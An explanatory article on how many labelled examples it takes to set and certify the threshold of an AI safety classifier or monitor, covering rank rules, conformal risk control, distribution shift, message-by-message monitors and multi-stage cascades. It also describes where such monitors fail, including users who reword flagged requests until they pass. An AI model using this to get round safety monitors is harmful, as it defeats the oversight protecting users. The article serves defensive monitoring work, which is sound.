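# How many samples it takes to set a safety classifier's threshold when its inputs change

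## What a threshold decides and what a sample-size guarantee promises

A safety classifier is a program that reads what people send to an AI system, or what the system sends back, and estimates whether it is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use such classifiers to block dangerous requests and to select conversations for human review. The classifier gives each input a numerical score, and here a higher score means the input is more likely to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every input that scores above it.

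Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, built a monitor for large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) this way, with a single threshold on the output of a separate checking model. It performed competitively with more elaborate statistical monitors. In their monitor, low scores rather than high ones indicate danger, but the logic is the same.

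To choose a threshold sensibly, the operator needs examples labelled as harmful or harmless. The developer keeps some labelled examples out of training for this purpose, and these form the calibration set. How large the set must be depends on what the operator wants to guarantee and for which future inputs.

### From score to decision

Two error rates describe any threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through, which is one minus the quantity that engineers call recall. Take nine labelled inputs and three possible thresholds:

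| Score | Label | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | flag | flag | flag |
| 0.91 | harmless | pass | flag | flag |
| 0.88 | harmful | pass | flag | flag |
| 0.74 | harmful | pass | flag | flag |
| 0.62 | harmless | pass | pass | flag |
| 0.55 | harmless | pass | pass | flag |
| 0.41 | harmful | pass | pass | flag |
| 0.30 | harmless | pass | pass | pass |
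| 0.08 | harmless | pass | pass | pass |
| False-positive rate | | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Miss rate | | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. No threshold brings both error rates to zero here, because one harmless input scored 0.91, higher than three of the four harmful ones. Eliminating both kinds of error would require a better classifier, one that scores every harmful input above every harmless one.

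*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off when Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, scored emails for phishing and spam. A stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%. The model returned only eleven distinct scores, so the threshold could be adjusted only in coarse steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned ten, and the threshold the paper's method selected for a 1% false-positive limit let through 43.6% of the phishing and spam emails.

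An operator can set the threshold by capping the false-positive rate and catching as many harmful inputs as possible under that cap. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) defines it as keeping the more important error at or below a limit α while minimising the other error. Once the scores are fixed, the operator picks the lowest threshold whose false-positive rate is at most α.

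The opposite choice is to cap the miss rate and flag as little as possible, by setting the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within the cap. Schirmer and colleagues give procedures for both choices, and knew of no existing LLM monitoring tool that guaranteed a limit on the miss rate. A deployed system can use both at different stages, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

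Capping one type of error does not cap the other. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that setting a detector's threshold from safe examples alone controls false positives but leaves the miss rate unbounded. An operator who wants to limit both needs a classifier for which some threshold satisfies both limits. In the table, capping false positives at 20% requires a threshold of at least 0.62, while allowing no misses requires one below 0.41. More labels would measure this conflict more precisely but would not remove it.

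### The running example

The calculations from here on use the same example. A chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, each made up of a user's message and the reply. Of these, 100 are harmful, so the prevalence, meaning the share of all inputs that are harmful, is 0.01%. The operator wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 0.1% and the miss rate is at most 5%.

The figures are invented, but the prevalence is realistic for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

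A false-positive rate of 0.1% on 999,900 harmless exchanges a day produces about 1,000 false alarms. The classifier correctly flags at most 100 harmful exchanges a day, or 95 if the miss rate is also at its limit, so at best one flag in eleven is correct. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. To make half the flags correct in real traffic, the operator would need a false-positive rate near 0.01%, a tenth of the limit.

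*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same arithmetic to computer security. It considers a hypothetical small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. If the detector judges records in groups of ten, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms are real. Axelsson thought staff would soon stop checking the alarms. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real.

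Low prevalence also means that violating the false-positive limit affects many more exchanges than violating the miss limit. If the true false-positive rate is 0.2%, reviewers face another 1,000 harmless exchanges every day, whereas a true miss rate of 10% lets five more harmful exchanges through. Which violation is worse depends on the harm and can't be determined statistically.

### Reading a guarantee aloud

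The operator can't observe the true false-positive rate, only the rate measured on the calibration set, which differs from the true rate by chance. If the operator chooses the threshold whose measured rate just meets the limit, the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Tong and colleagues simulated this method with a 5% limit on 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, where about half the points corresponded to harmless inputs. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the data into parts and averages the rates measured on each, did no better.

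A usable guarantee allows for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative. In the running example, the guarantee is that the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set.

The margin, or tolerance ε, is how far the true rate may lie from the estimate or target. If the chosen threshold flagged 0.06% of the harmless calibration examples and ε is 0.04 percentage points, the guarantee allows a true rate of up to 0.10%.

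The 95% is how often the whole procedure works, so its failure probability, written δ, is 5%. This is the chance that the operator draws a calibration set so unrepresentative that the true rate exceeds 0.1%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also explains δ as the chance that the limit fails because of a bad calibration set. Some papers, including Schirmer and colleagues', use ε for the limit itself.

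δ is the probability that the calibration set yields a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit, not the share of days on which the system will exceed it. The operator draws the calibration set once, so if the resulting rate is too high, it stays too high every day until somebody recalibrates. Daily counts still fluctuate around the true rate. If that rate is exactly 0.1% and exchanges are independent, the daily number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 32, so a day with 1,050 of them does not show that the true rate exceeds the limit.

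Some methods offer a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues compare the two and find that the high-probability guarantee gives a more cautious threshold and typically needs more calibration data. The difference matters when an unlucky calibration set would lead to a very bad threshold. Suppose 95% of calibration sets lead to a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the other 5% lead to 1.05%. The average is exactly 0.1%, so the average guarantee holds, yet one operator in twenty gets about 10,500 false alarms a day. The method of Bista and colleagues gives the average guarantee, but the running example requires the high-probability one.

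### One threshold fixed beforehand, or every threshold at once

If the operator chooses a threshold of 0.9 before seeing any calibration labels, the measured false-positive rate at 0.9 is a plain average over random examples. A standard confidence bound therefore applies to it, and the resulting guarantee covers that one threshold.

Operators usually compare the measured error rates of many thresholds and pick one that seems good. Some of those rates will be too favourable by chance, and operators tend to pick the thresholds that have them. A bound that fails 5% of the time for each threshold separately can therefore fail more often for the one they pick.

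In *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) measured how often an upper bound on the miss rate fails when it is computed from the same data used to choose the threshold. Their classifier listed the objects in a photograph, and they chose the threshold that minimised the sum of the measured miss rate and the measured false-positive rate. They then computed the bound using a method that is valid only when the analyst fixes the limit in advance. The bound was supposed to fail at most 10% of the time, but the true miss rate exceeded it 14% of the time, both with 300 calibration examples and with 500.

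One remedy is a guarantee that covers every threshold at once. Uniform convergence means that the measured error rates of all candidate thresholds are simultaneously close to the true ones. The operator can then choose a threshold by any method, even by looking at a graph, because none of the measured rates is misleading. Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound of this type for error rates that only increase or only decrease as the threshold rises.

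With a finite list of candidates, the operator can instead divide the failure probability among them. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) did this for an image classifier that may decline to answer. He listed 315 rules in advance (five kinds of score, 21 thresholds and three calibration-set sizes) and allowed each rule's bound a failure probability of 5% divided by 315, or about 0.016%. The chance that any of the 315 bounds fails is then at most 5%, so the operator can choose any of the rules. This method, the Bonferroni correction, makes every bound looser. With 250 calibration images, Gogulapati could not certify any threshold at a 5% error rate for two of the five scores.

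A third route needs no extra margin, but the operator must choose the threshold by a fixed rule. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) relies on some error rates only falling as a parameter rises, as the false-positive rate does when the threshold rises. The operator starts at the highest threshold and moves down, computing an ordinary upper bound on the false-positive rate at each step, for as long as the bound stays below the limit. The operator can end up too low only by passing the point where the true rate crosses 0.1%, which requires an acceptable bound at that point. The point is unknown but does not depend on the sample, so a bound that is valid for one fixed threshold is enough, and it fails there with probability at most δ. This argument covers only this stopping rule. An operator who lowers the threshold further after looking at the miss rate needs one of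 the other corrections.

### The independence assumption and how it fails

All these guarantees depend on the independence assumption, under which calibration and future inputs are separate random draws from one fixed distribution. The training data may come from elsewhere, as *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* points out, but the scores must be fixed before anyone uses the calibration labels.

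When the assumption fails, a larger calibration set may not help. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection, after the same filtering. With 10,000 examples, chance typically moves a 1% rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap, and more WildChat messages would not have closed it.

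The assumption can fail in several ways, and each calls for its own remedy:

- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the right label for any given input stays the same. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, and one detector then flagged roughly 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.
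- Label shift is a change in prevalence while harmful inputs and harmless inputs each look as they did before. If harmful exchanges in the running example rose from 100 to 200 a day, both error rates would stay put, but the share of correct flags could rise from about 9% to about 17%.
- Drift is a gradual change of the input distribution over time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) treats the traffic of a deployed safety classifier as changing in this way, so that how well the classifier follows its written policy becomes a function of time.
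- Reuse of data by the developer means that someone adjusts the classifier in the light of the calibration labels and then sets the new threshold on the same labels. Bista and colleagues accordingly advise that after any update the developer freeze the new scorer, collect fresh harmless examples and calibrate again before deployment.
- An adaptive user is someone whose next input depends on how the system treated earlier ones. A person who rewords a flagged request until it passes produces inputs that depend on the threshold itself, so they are no longer independent draws from the distribution behind the calibration set.

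## How many examples one threshold needs when traffic is stable

When traffic meets the independence assumption, the number of examples an operator needs depends on the guarantee they want and on how tightly the method bounds chance error. In the running example, the operator wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. Bounding the error of every threshold at once takes about 7.4 million harmless examples, while choosing the threshold by rank takes at least 2,995. If the operator instead accepts a guarantee that holds only on average, they need at least 999.

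These counts cover only harmless examples, because only a harmless input can be a false positive. Harmless examples are easy to find, since only about five in 50,000 randomly sampled exchanges are harmful. The same formulas apply to the miss rate if you count harmful examples instead, but harmful examples are scarce.

### Covering every threshold at once

Uniform convergence lets the operator choose any threshold after looking at the data. The number of examples it requires depends on how flexible the candidate rules are. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of yes/no rules can label in every possible way.

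Thresholds on one score have VC dimension 1 because they can label any single input both ways, but can't label any pair of inputs in all four ways. For example, a threshold of 0.5 flags an input that scores 0.6, and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. But no threshold can flag that input and let through one that scores 0.8.

For a family this simple, statisticians have a sharper result than the general theory provides. Let F(t) be the true share of harmless inputs that score at most t, and let Fₙ(t) be the same share among n calibration examples. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (1956), with the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, limits the largest gap between the two:

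P(largest gap over all t > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The false-positive rate at threshold t is 1 − F(t), so the same limit applies to it. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose the operator accepts a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points (ε = 0.0005) and picks the lowest threshold that flags at most 0.05% of the calibration examples. With δ = 0.05, n is about 7.4 million, more than a week of the chatbot's entire traffic. Halving the tolerance would quadruple n.

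Covering every threshold doesn't raise the number of samples needed, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for one threshold fixed in advance, gives the same formula when it limits errors in both directions. If the operator worries only about underestimating the rate, the count falls to ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), or 6.0 million.

### Additive and relative accuracy

The required number of examples is large because the same additive tolerance applies at every false-positive rate. A rate p measured on n examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). With 10,000 examples, that is 0.5 percentage points when the true rate is 50% but only about 0.03 percentage points when it is 0.1%. The formula for n does not contain p, so it must allow for the worst case, a rate of 50%, even though nobody would use a threshold with a rate that high.

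A relative requirement avoids this. The operator could ask that a threshold with a true rate of 0.1% should rarely measure below half of that. The Chernoff bound, which does take p into account, limits the probability of measuring less than (1 − γ)p to exp(−γ²np/2). The number of examples is then

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / (γ²p)

For p = 0.1% and γ = ½, this comes to about 24,000 examples. The additive formula gives 6.0 million, which is 250 times as many. In general the ratio is 1/(4p), so it falls to 5 when p is 5%.

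### Choosing the threshold by rank

The Chernoff calculation covers one fixed threshold, but the operator has to find one. Tong and colleagues give a rule for finding it that uses exact probabilities instead of a bound. The operator scores n harmless examples not used in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the k-th score as the threshold, so only k remains to be chosen.

Let t* be the score that exactly a share α of harmless inputs exceed. The k-th calibration score is too low only if it falls below t*, and for that to happen at least k of the n examples must score below t*. Each example does so independently with probability 1 − α. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is therefore at most

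v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j examples out of n. The operator takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.

Of the n calibration examples, n − k score above the threshold and are false alarms. If the true false alarm rate were exactly α, the probability of seeing n − k or fewer false alarms would be v(k). The operator keeps lowering the threshold as long as v(k) stays small.

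The rule works with any score distribution and any classifier, as long as the examples are independent. In the simulation described earlier, where matching the measured rate to the limit failed about half the time, Tong and colleagues' rule kept at least 95% of thresholds within the limit. Researchers still use the rule; *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates it for data in multi-dimensional arrays, with α and δ both set to 10% by default.

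The rule needs a minimum number of examples. The most cautious choice is the highest calibration score, k = n, for which v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that exceeds δ, every lower score fails too, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains. The operator therefore needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, this gives 59 examples for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. (Tong and colleagues list two other cases but swap the answers. The correct figures are 29 examples for a 10% limit with δ = 5%, and 45 for a 5% limit with δ = 10%.) The minimum applies to the held-out examples, not to the training data.

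This minimum matters most when the class whose errors must be limited is rare. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where the priority was not to miss one. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations were followed by a mass killing, and the method holds out half of those 60. With 30 examples, it cannot limit the miss rate to less than about 7.4% at 90% confidence. They suggested a limit of 20% because a stricter one would have produced too many false warnings.

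### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal risk control gives only the average guarantee described earlier, so it needs fewer examples. As Schirmer and colleagues state the method, the operator adds a small correction to the measured rate R and picks the lowest threshold for which

(n/(n + 1)) R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

This is the same as requiring (false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. Even with no false alarms, n + 1 must be at least 1/α, so a 0.1% limit requires at least 999 examples.

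The correction follows from symmetry. A new harmless input and 999 calibration examples have 1,000 scores between them, and each is equally likely to be the highest. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, the new input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above it.

With 999 examples, about 37% of operators would get a threshold whose true false-positive rate is above 0.1%. One operator in twenty would get a rate above 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms a day. With 50,000 examples, nearly half would still get a rate above 0.1%, but only one in twenty would get a rate above 0.124%. An operator with that much data might reasonably accept a guarantee that holds only on average.

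In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied an average guarantee of this kind to robots and to a system that warns drivers of danger. They limited missed warnings, so they calibrated on dangerous situations. They found that about 1.5/ε − 1 examples worked well in practice, where ε is the limit on the miss rate. For a 5% limit, that is about 30 examples.

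Luo and colleagues also point out that the average guarantee holds despite some dependence between future inputs, as long as each one is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of them together is equally likely. If new inputs resemble one another, failures can come in clusters. They consider this tolerable for a single driver, who rarely faces more than one collision, but less so for a company with a large fleet, whose situation is more like a chatbot operator's.

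High-probability risk control gives the stricter guarantee. It is the earlier procedure of lowering the threshold while an upper confidence bound on the error rate stays within the limit. With an exact binomial bound, this is the same as Tong and colleagues' rank rule. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also handles errors measured on a continuous scale but is slightly looser for yes/no errors. With 50,000 examples and a 0.1% limit, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows 35 false alarms in the calibration set, while the exact bound allows 38.

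### What more examples buy

The table applies the methods to the 0.1% limit. The second column gives the tolerance, in percentage points, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The fourth column gives the average true false-positive rate of the threshold the rank rule selects.

| Harmless examples | Tolerance at every threshold | False alarms allowed by the rank rule | Average true rate under the rank rule | False alarms allowed by conformal risk control |
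|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 4.30 | no valid threshold | – | 0 |
| 2,995 | 2.48 | 0 | 0.033% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.36 | 4 | 0.050% | 9 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 38 | 0.078% | 49 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 83 | 0.084% | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 947 | 0.095% | 999 |

Even with a million examples, the uniform bound's tolerance is larger than the 0.1% limit, so it cannot certify any threshold at that limit. The rank rule can certify one with 2,995 examples by setting it at the highest harmless score in the sample. On average, only 0.033% of harmless inputs score above that threshold, which is a third of what the limit permits, so the operator misses harmful inputs that a lower threshold would have caught.

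A threshold set by one extreme score is also erratic. One calibration set in twenty gives a threshold with an actual false-positive rate below 0.0017%, about a sixtieth of the limit. A single harmful example that a reviewer mislabels as harmless can raise the threshold to its own score.

How much this reduces detection depends on the classifier. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless inputs and 5 for harmful ones. With unlimited data, the best threshold would miss 2.8% of harmful inputs. With 2,995 examples, 90% of calibration sets give a miss rate between 2.8% and 20%, and about 70% of all sets give one above the running example's 5% limit. With 50,000 examples, the range narrows to between 2.8% and 4.0%, and fewer than one set in 1,000 exceeds 5%. Going from 50,000 to a million examples could lower the average miss rate by at most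 about half a percentage point.

The rank rule also requires little labeling, because it uses only the top of the sorted list. With 50,000 examples, the threshold is the 39th-highest harmless score. If the operator draws 50,000 exchanges at random and sorts them by score, reviewers can start at the top and stop once they have found 39 harmless ones, which would take about 44 exchanges. They don't have to label the remaining 49,956, because the few harmful exchanges among them barely change n.

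The operator also has to check the miss rate. The rank rule uses no harmful examples to set the threshold, so an ordinary binomial bound computed from a separate set of harmful examples is valid. Tong and colleagues use this idea to draw the NP-ROC band, a graph that shows the probable range of the detection rate at each false-positive limit. To be 95% confident that both bounds hold, the operator can allow each a 2.5% chance of failing. This raises the minimum to 3,688 harmless examples and 72 harmful ones, provided the classifier catches all 72.

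### Why far fewer examples cannot work

The minimum of 2,995 applies to any procedure that accepts a threshold after seeing no false alarms among n examples, not only to the rank rule. If the true false-positive rate at that threshold is just above 0.1%, the sample will still contain no false alarms with probability of about 0.999ⁿ. For n below 2,995 this probability is more than 5%, so the procedure would break its guarantee. When the limit α is small, the minimum is roughly ln(1/δ)/α, or about 3/α at 95% confidence.

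An operator can use fewer examples than this by making an assumption about the scores, such as that the highest ones follow a normal curve. The threshold could then lie beyond every score in the sample. But the guarantee would depend on that assumption, and a small sample has too few scores near the threshold to test it.

Luo and colleagues prove that the average guarantee also has a lower limit on the number of examples, for warning systems that use only the ranking of the scores. In the running example, a rule with n harmless examples and an average false-positive limit α can catch at most a share (n + 1)α of harmful inputs. With 99 examples and a 0.1% limit, that is 10%. Even flagging only the inputs that score above all 99 examples would produce an average false-positive rate of 1%, so to stay within the limit the operator could flag only one in ten of those inputs, chosen at random.

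Luo and colleagues say conformal methods reduce the number of examples needed from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε. Their comparison exaggerates the gap because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, a loose bound, for the high-probability guarantee. For a 5% limit, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 examples even if the sample contains no errors. The rank rule requires 59 for the same guarantee, and the average guarantee requires 19. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from replacing the loose bound, and only a factor of about three comes from weakening the guarantee.

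Learning theory has the same two growth rates. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the best possible sample sizes for learning a rule from a family with VC dimension d. The number of examples is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε if some rule in the family makes no errors, and to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in general. No algorithm can improve on the general rate by more than a constant factor. These results concern the overall error rate, so they do not rule out the rank rule's smaller numbers for a low false-positive limit. But an operator who wants a fixed additive tolerance at any error rate needs a number of examples that grows as 1/ε².

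### Conversations scored message by message

So far each input has had one score. A monitor that watches a conversation produces a new score at every step, and Schirmer and colleagues raise the alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. When high scores indicate danger, a conversation triggers the alarm if and only if its highest score crosses the threshold, so calibration needs only that score from each conversation.

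All the sample sizes above then count conversations. The messages within a conversation may depend on one another in any way, as long as the conversations are independent. Calibrating on single messages would break the guarantee, because if each harmless message had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a conversation of 20 messages would have about a 2% chance.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Na's classifier, ResponseGuard, rereads a chatbot's answer after each new sentence and stops it when the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose that threshold to stop harmful answers early rather than to keep the false-positive rate low.

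Schirmer and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences and tested the monitor on three kinds of data:

- Step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, where a wrong final answer counted as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B, a weaker model, solved 26%. A separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning scored each step.
- Conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke a language model into harmful replies. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier from Meta, scored the conversation after each turn.
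- Single exchanges from a dataset called FineHarm, scored word by word by a small model that its developers had trained on that dataset's training portion.

Both conformal risk control and high-probability risk control kept false alarms within the limit on all three. Conformal risk control, which guarantees the limit only on average, caught somewhat more wrong answers in the mathematics test, as expected from its less cautious threshold. One of the more elaborate monitors exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. A further test compared different scores at limits from 5% to 50%. Setting a threshold for limits this loose takes few examples, so the results are only weak evidence of how such a monitor would perform at a limit of 0.1%.

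Detection depended mainly on the score. On FineHarm the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs, but with Llama Guard on the red-teaming conversations it caught fewer than 80%, even at the loosest limits. The mathematics data allow a cleaner comparison because only the score changed. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong answers with the checking model's score and about 50% with the probabilities that Mistral had assigned to its own words.

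More calibration data would not have closed these gaps because, as Luo and colleagues note, overlapping scores limit detection however large the sample. The same applies to detectors built without harmful examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, the best such detector for Llama 3 scored an unsafe input higher than a safe one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.2% for a simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

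### Ties and saturated scores

The rank rule's probabilities are exact only if no two inputs have the same score. With ties, the false-positive guarantee still holds, but the rule can become useless. Suppose 60 of the 50,000 harmless calibration examples score 1.00, the maximum. The rule allows 38 false alarms, and any threshold below 1.00 produces at least 60. The operator has to set the threshold at 1.00, which no input can exceed, so the classifier never flags anything.

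Breaking ties at random solves the formal problem. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out, identifies the rule that detects the most under a false-alarm limit. That rule flags every input above the threshold and flags inputs exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability. Luo and colleagues also break ties with a random draw. The operator can attach a random number to every score, in calibration and in use, and rank tied inputs by that number. In the example, the classifier would then flag about 63% of the inputs that score 1.00.

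This restores some detection, but two people who send the same message may get different treatment, and someone whose message is blocked can send it again. Random numbers also carry no information about which of the tied inputs are harmful. If the ties arise only because software rounded probabilities such as 0.99997 to 1.00, storing the unrounded values is better.

Some language-model classifiers produce many tied scores. Na examined a reasoning guard, a classifier that writes an explanation of about 238 tokens (words or parts of words) before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When he limited false positives to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A likely cause is that the verdict is usually fixed by the time the model finishes the explanation, so the probability of the final word barely reflects how doubtful the case was.

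ResponseGuard, which gives a probability without writing an explanation, spread its scores more evenly. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, so there is room to adjust its threshold. Na tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, so others may behave differently.

An operator can check for saturation before labeling any exchanges by counting how many in a random sample of traffic receive the highest score. In the running example, only 0.01% of exchanges are harmful. If clearly more than 0.11% of all exchanges receive the highest score, then more than 0.1% of harmless ones do, and no fixed threshold can flag that score and stay within the limit.

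## Tuning several thresholds and weights together

Deployed safety systems often have more than one number to tune. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues built to guard the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks exchanges in two stages. First, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its reply, using a weighted sum of numbers the model computes internally. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes those numbers anyway. If the probe's score exceeds an escalation threshold, a second classifier, trained from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange too. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, and flags the exchange if the total exceeds a final threshold.

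The first stage escalates exchanges but never blocks them, so many false alarms are acceptable. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In the running example, these rates would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags a day.

The operator of such a cascade must choose the escalation threshold, the mixing weight and the final threshold. The rank rule can't choose all three at once, because it sorts examples by a single score and here the order changes with the weight. Uniform convergence still works, but the operator first has to work out how flexible the family of classifiers defined by these three numbers is.

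### Losses that come in degrees

The VC dimension measures flexibility only for yes/no outcomes, but some mistakes come in degrees. For example, a monitor like ResponseGuard stops an answer at the first sentence that scores above the threshold. Its loss on that answer could be the number of harmless sentences it withholds plus the number of harmful ones it lets through.

The VC idea extends to such losses if we give each example a target and record only whether its loss is above or below that target. A family of loss functions pseudo-shatters a set of examples if, for some fixed choice of targets, every combination of "above" and "below" occurs at some setting of the tuned numbers. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the family pseudo-shatters. For yes/no losses, it equals the VC dimension. David Pollard defined the pseudo-dimension in 1984, and *Provably Data-driven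 Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) still uses his definition.

Suppose two answers each have two sentences, and only the second sentence in each is harmful. The sentences score 0.30 and 0.70 in answer A, and 0.50 and 0.90 in answer B.

| Threshold | Loss on answer A | Loss on answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (stops too early) | 1 (stops too early) |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 (stops too early) |
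| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 (never stops) | 0 |

With a target of ½ for both answers, the four thresholds produce all four combinations, so the pseudo-dimension is at least 2. A threshold that only decides whether to flag has dimension 1. The monitor's dimension is higher because it can err in two directions on the same answer.

Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, state the sample size that follows. If every loss lies between 0 and H and the pseudo-dimension is d, it is enough to have

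n = c (H/ε)² (d + ln(1/δ))

independent examples, where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the sample is then within ε of the true average for every setting at once. If the operator picks the setting with the lowest measured loss, its true loss is at most 2ε above the best possible. The chosen setting may look better than it is by up to ε, and the best one may look worse than it is by the same amount.

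Some versions of the theorem, such as the one in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (2015), multiply d by ln(H/ε), which is about 7.6 for H = 1 and ε = 0.0005. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues explain in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) that the extra logarithm for yes/no rules comes from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original proof, which compares the sample with a second, imaginary one. Later proofs avoid the logarithm by chaining, which approximates each rule by a series of closer and closer representatives.

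### Counting pieces

A pseudo-dimension is hard to find directly from the definition, but research on tuning algorithms offers a practical method. Gupta and Roughgarden asked how many sample problems are enough to choose an algorithm's parameters. One of their examples was a US government auction of broadcasting spectrum, which ranked television stations by a formula that weighed a station's value against its interference with others. The designers had settled on the formula by trial and error on synthetic examples. *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (Balcan, 2020) surveys this field, which is now known by the same name.

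The method is to hold one example fixed and treat its loss as a function of the tuned parameter. When the parameter is a threshold, the loss stays constant until the threshold passes one of the example's scores, and then it may jump.

Balcan proves that if each example's loss has at most N constant pieces, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order log N. Each example has at most N − 1 points where its loss jumps. Mark the jumps of m examples on one line. They divide it into at most (N − 1)m + 1 intervals, and no loss changes within an interval, so the m examples show at most that many combinations of "above" and "below". Pseudo-shattering requires 2ᵐ combinations, which is possible only if

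2ᵐ ≤ (N − 1)m + 1

The left side doubles with each added example while the right side grows by a fixed amount, so m can't be much larger than log N.

For a single threshold and a yes/no decision, N is 2. The inequality holds for m = 1 (2 ≤ 2) and fails for m = 2 (4 > 3), so the dimension is 1, as found earlier.

The streaming monitor can stop an answer of T sentences at any sentence or let it finish. Raising the threshold can only delay or prevent the alarm, so the loss as a function of the threshold has at most T + 1 pieces. The dimension is therefore at most 2 for two-sentence answers, 7 for 20 sentences and 13 for 1,000. The two-sentence bound matches the table.

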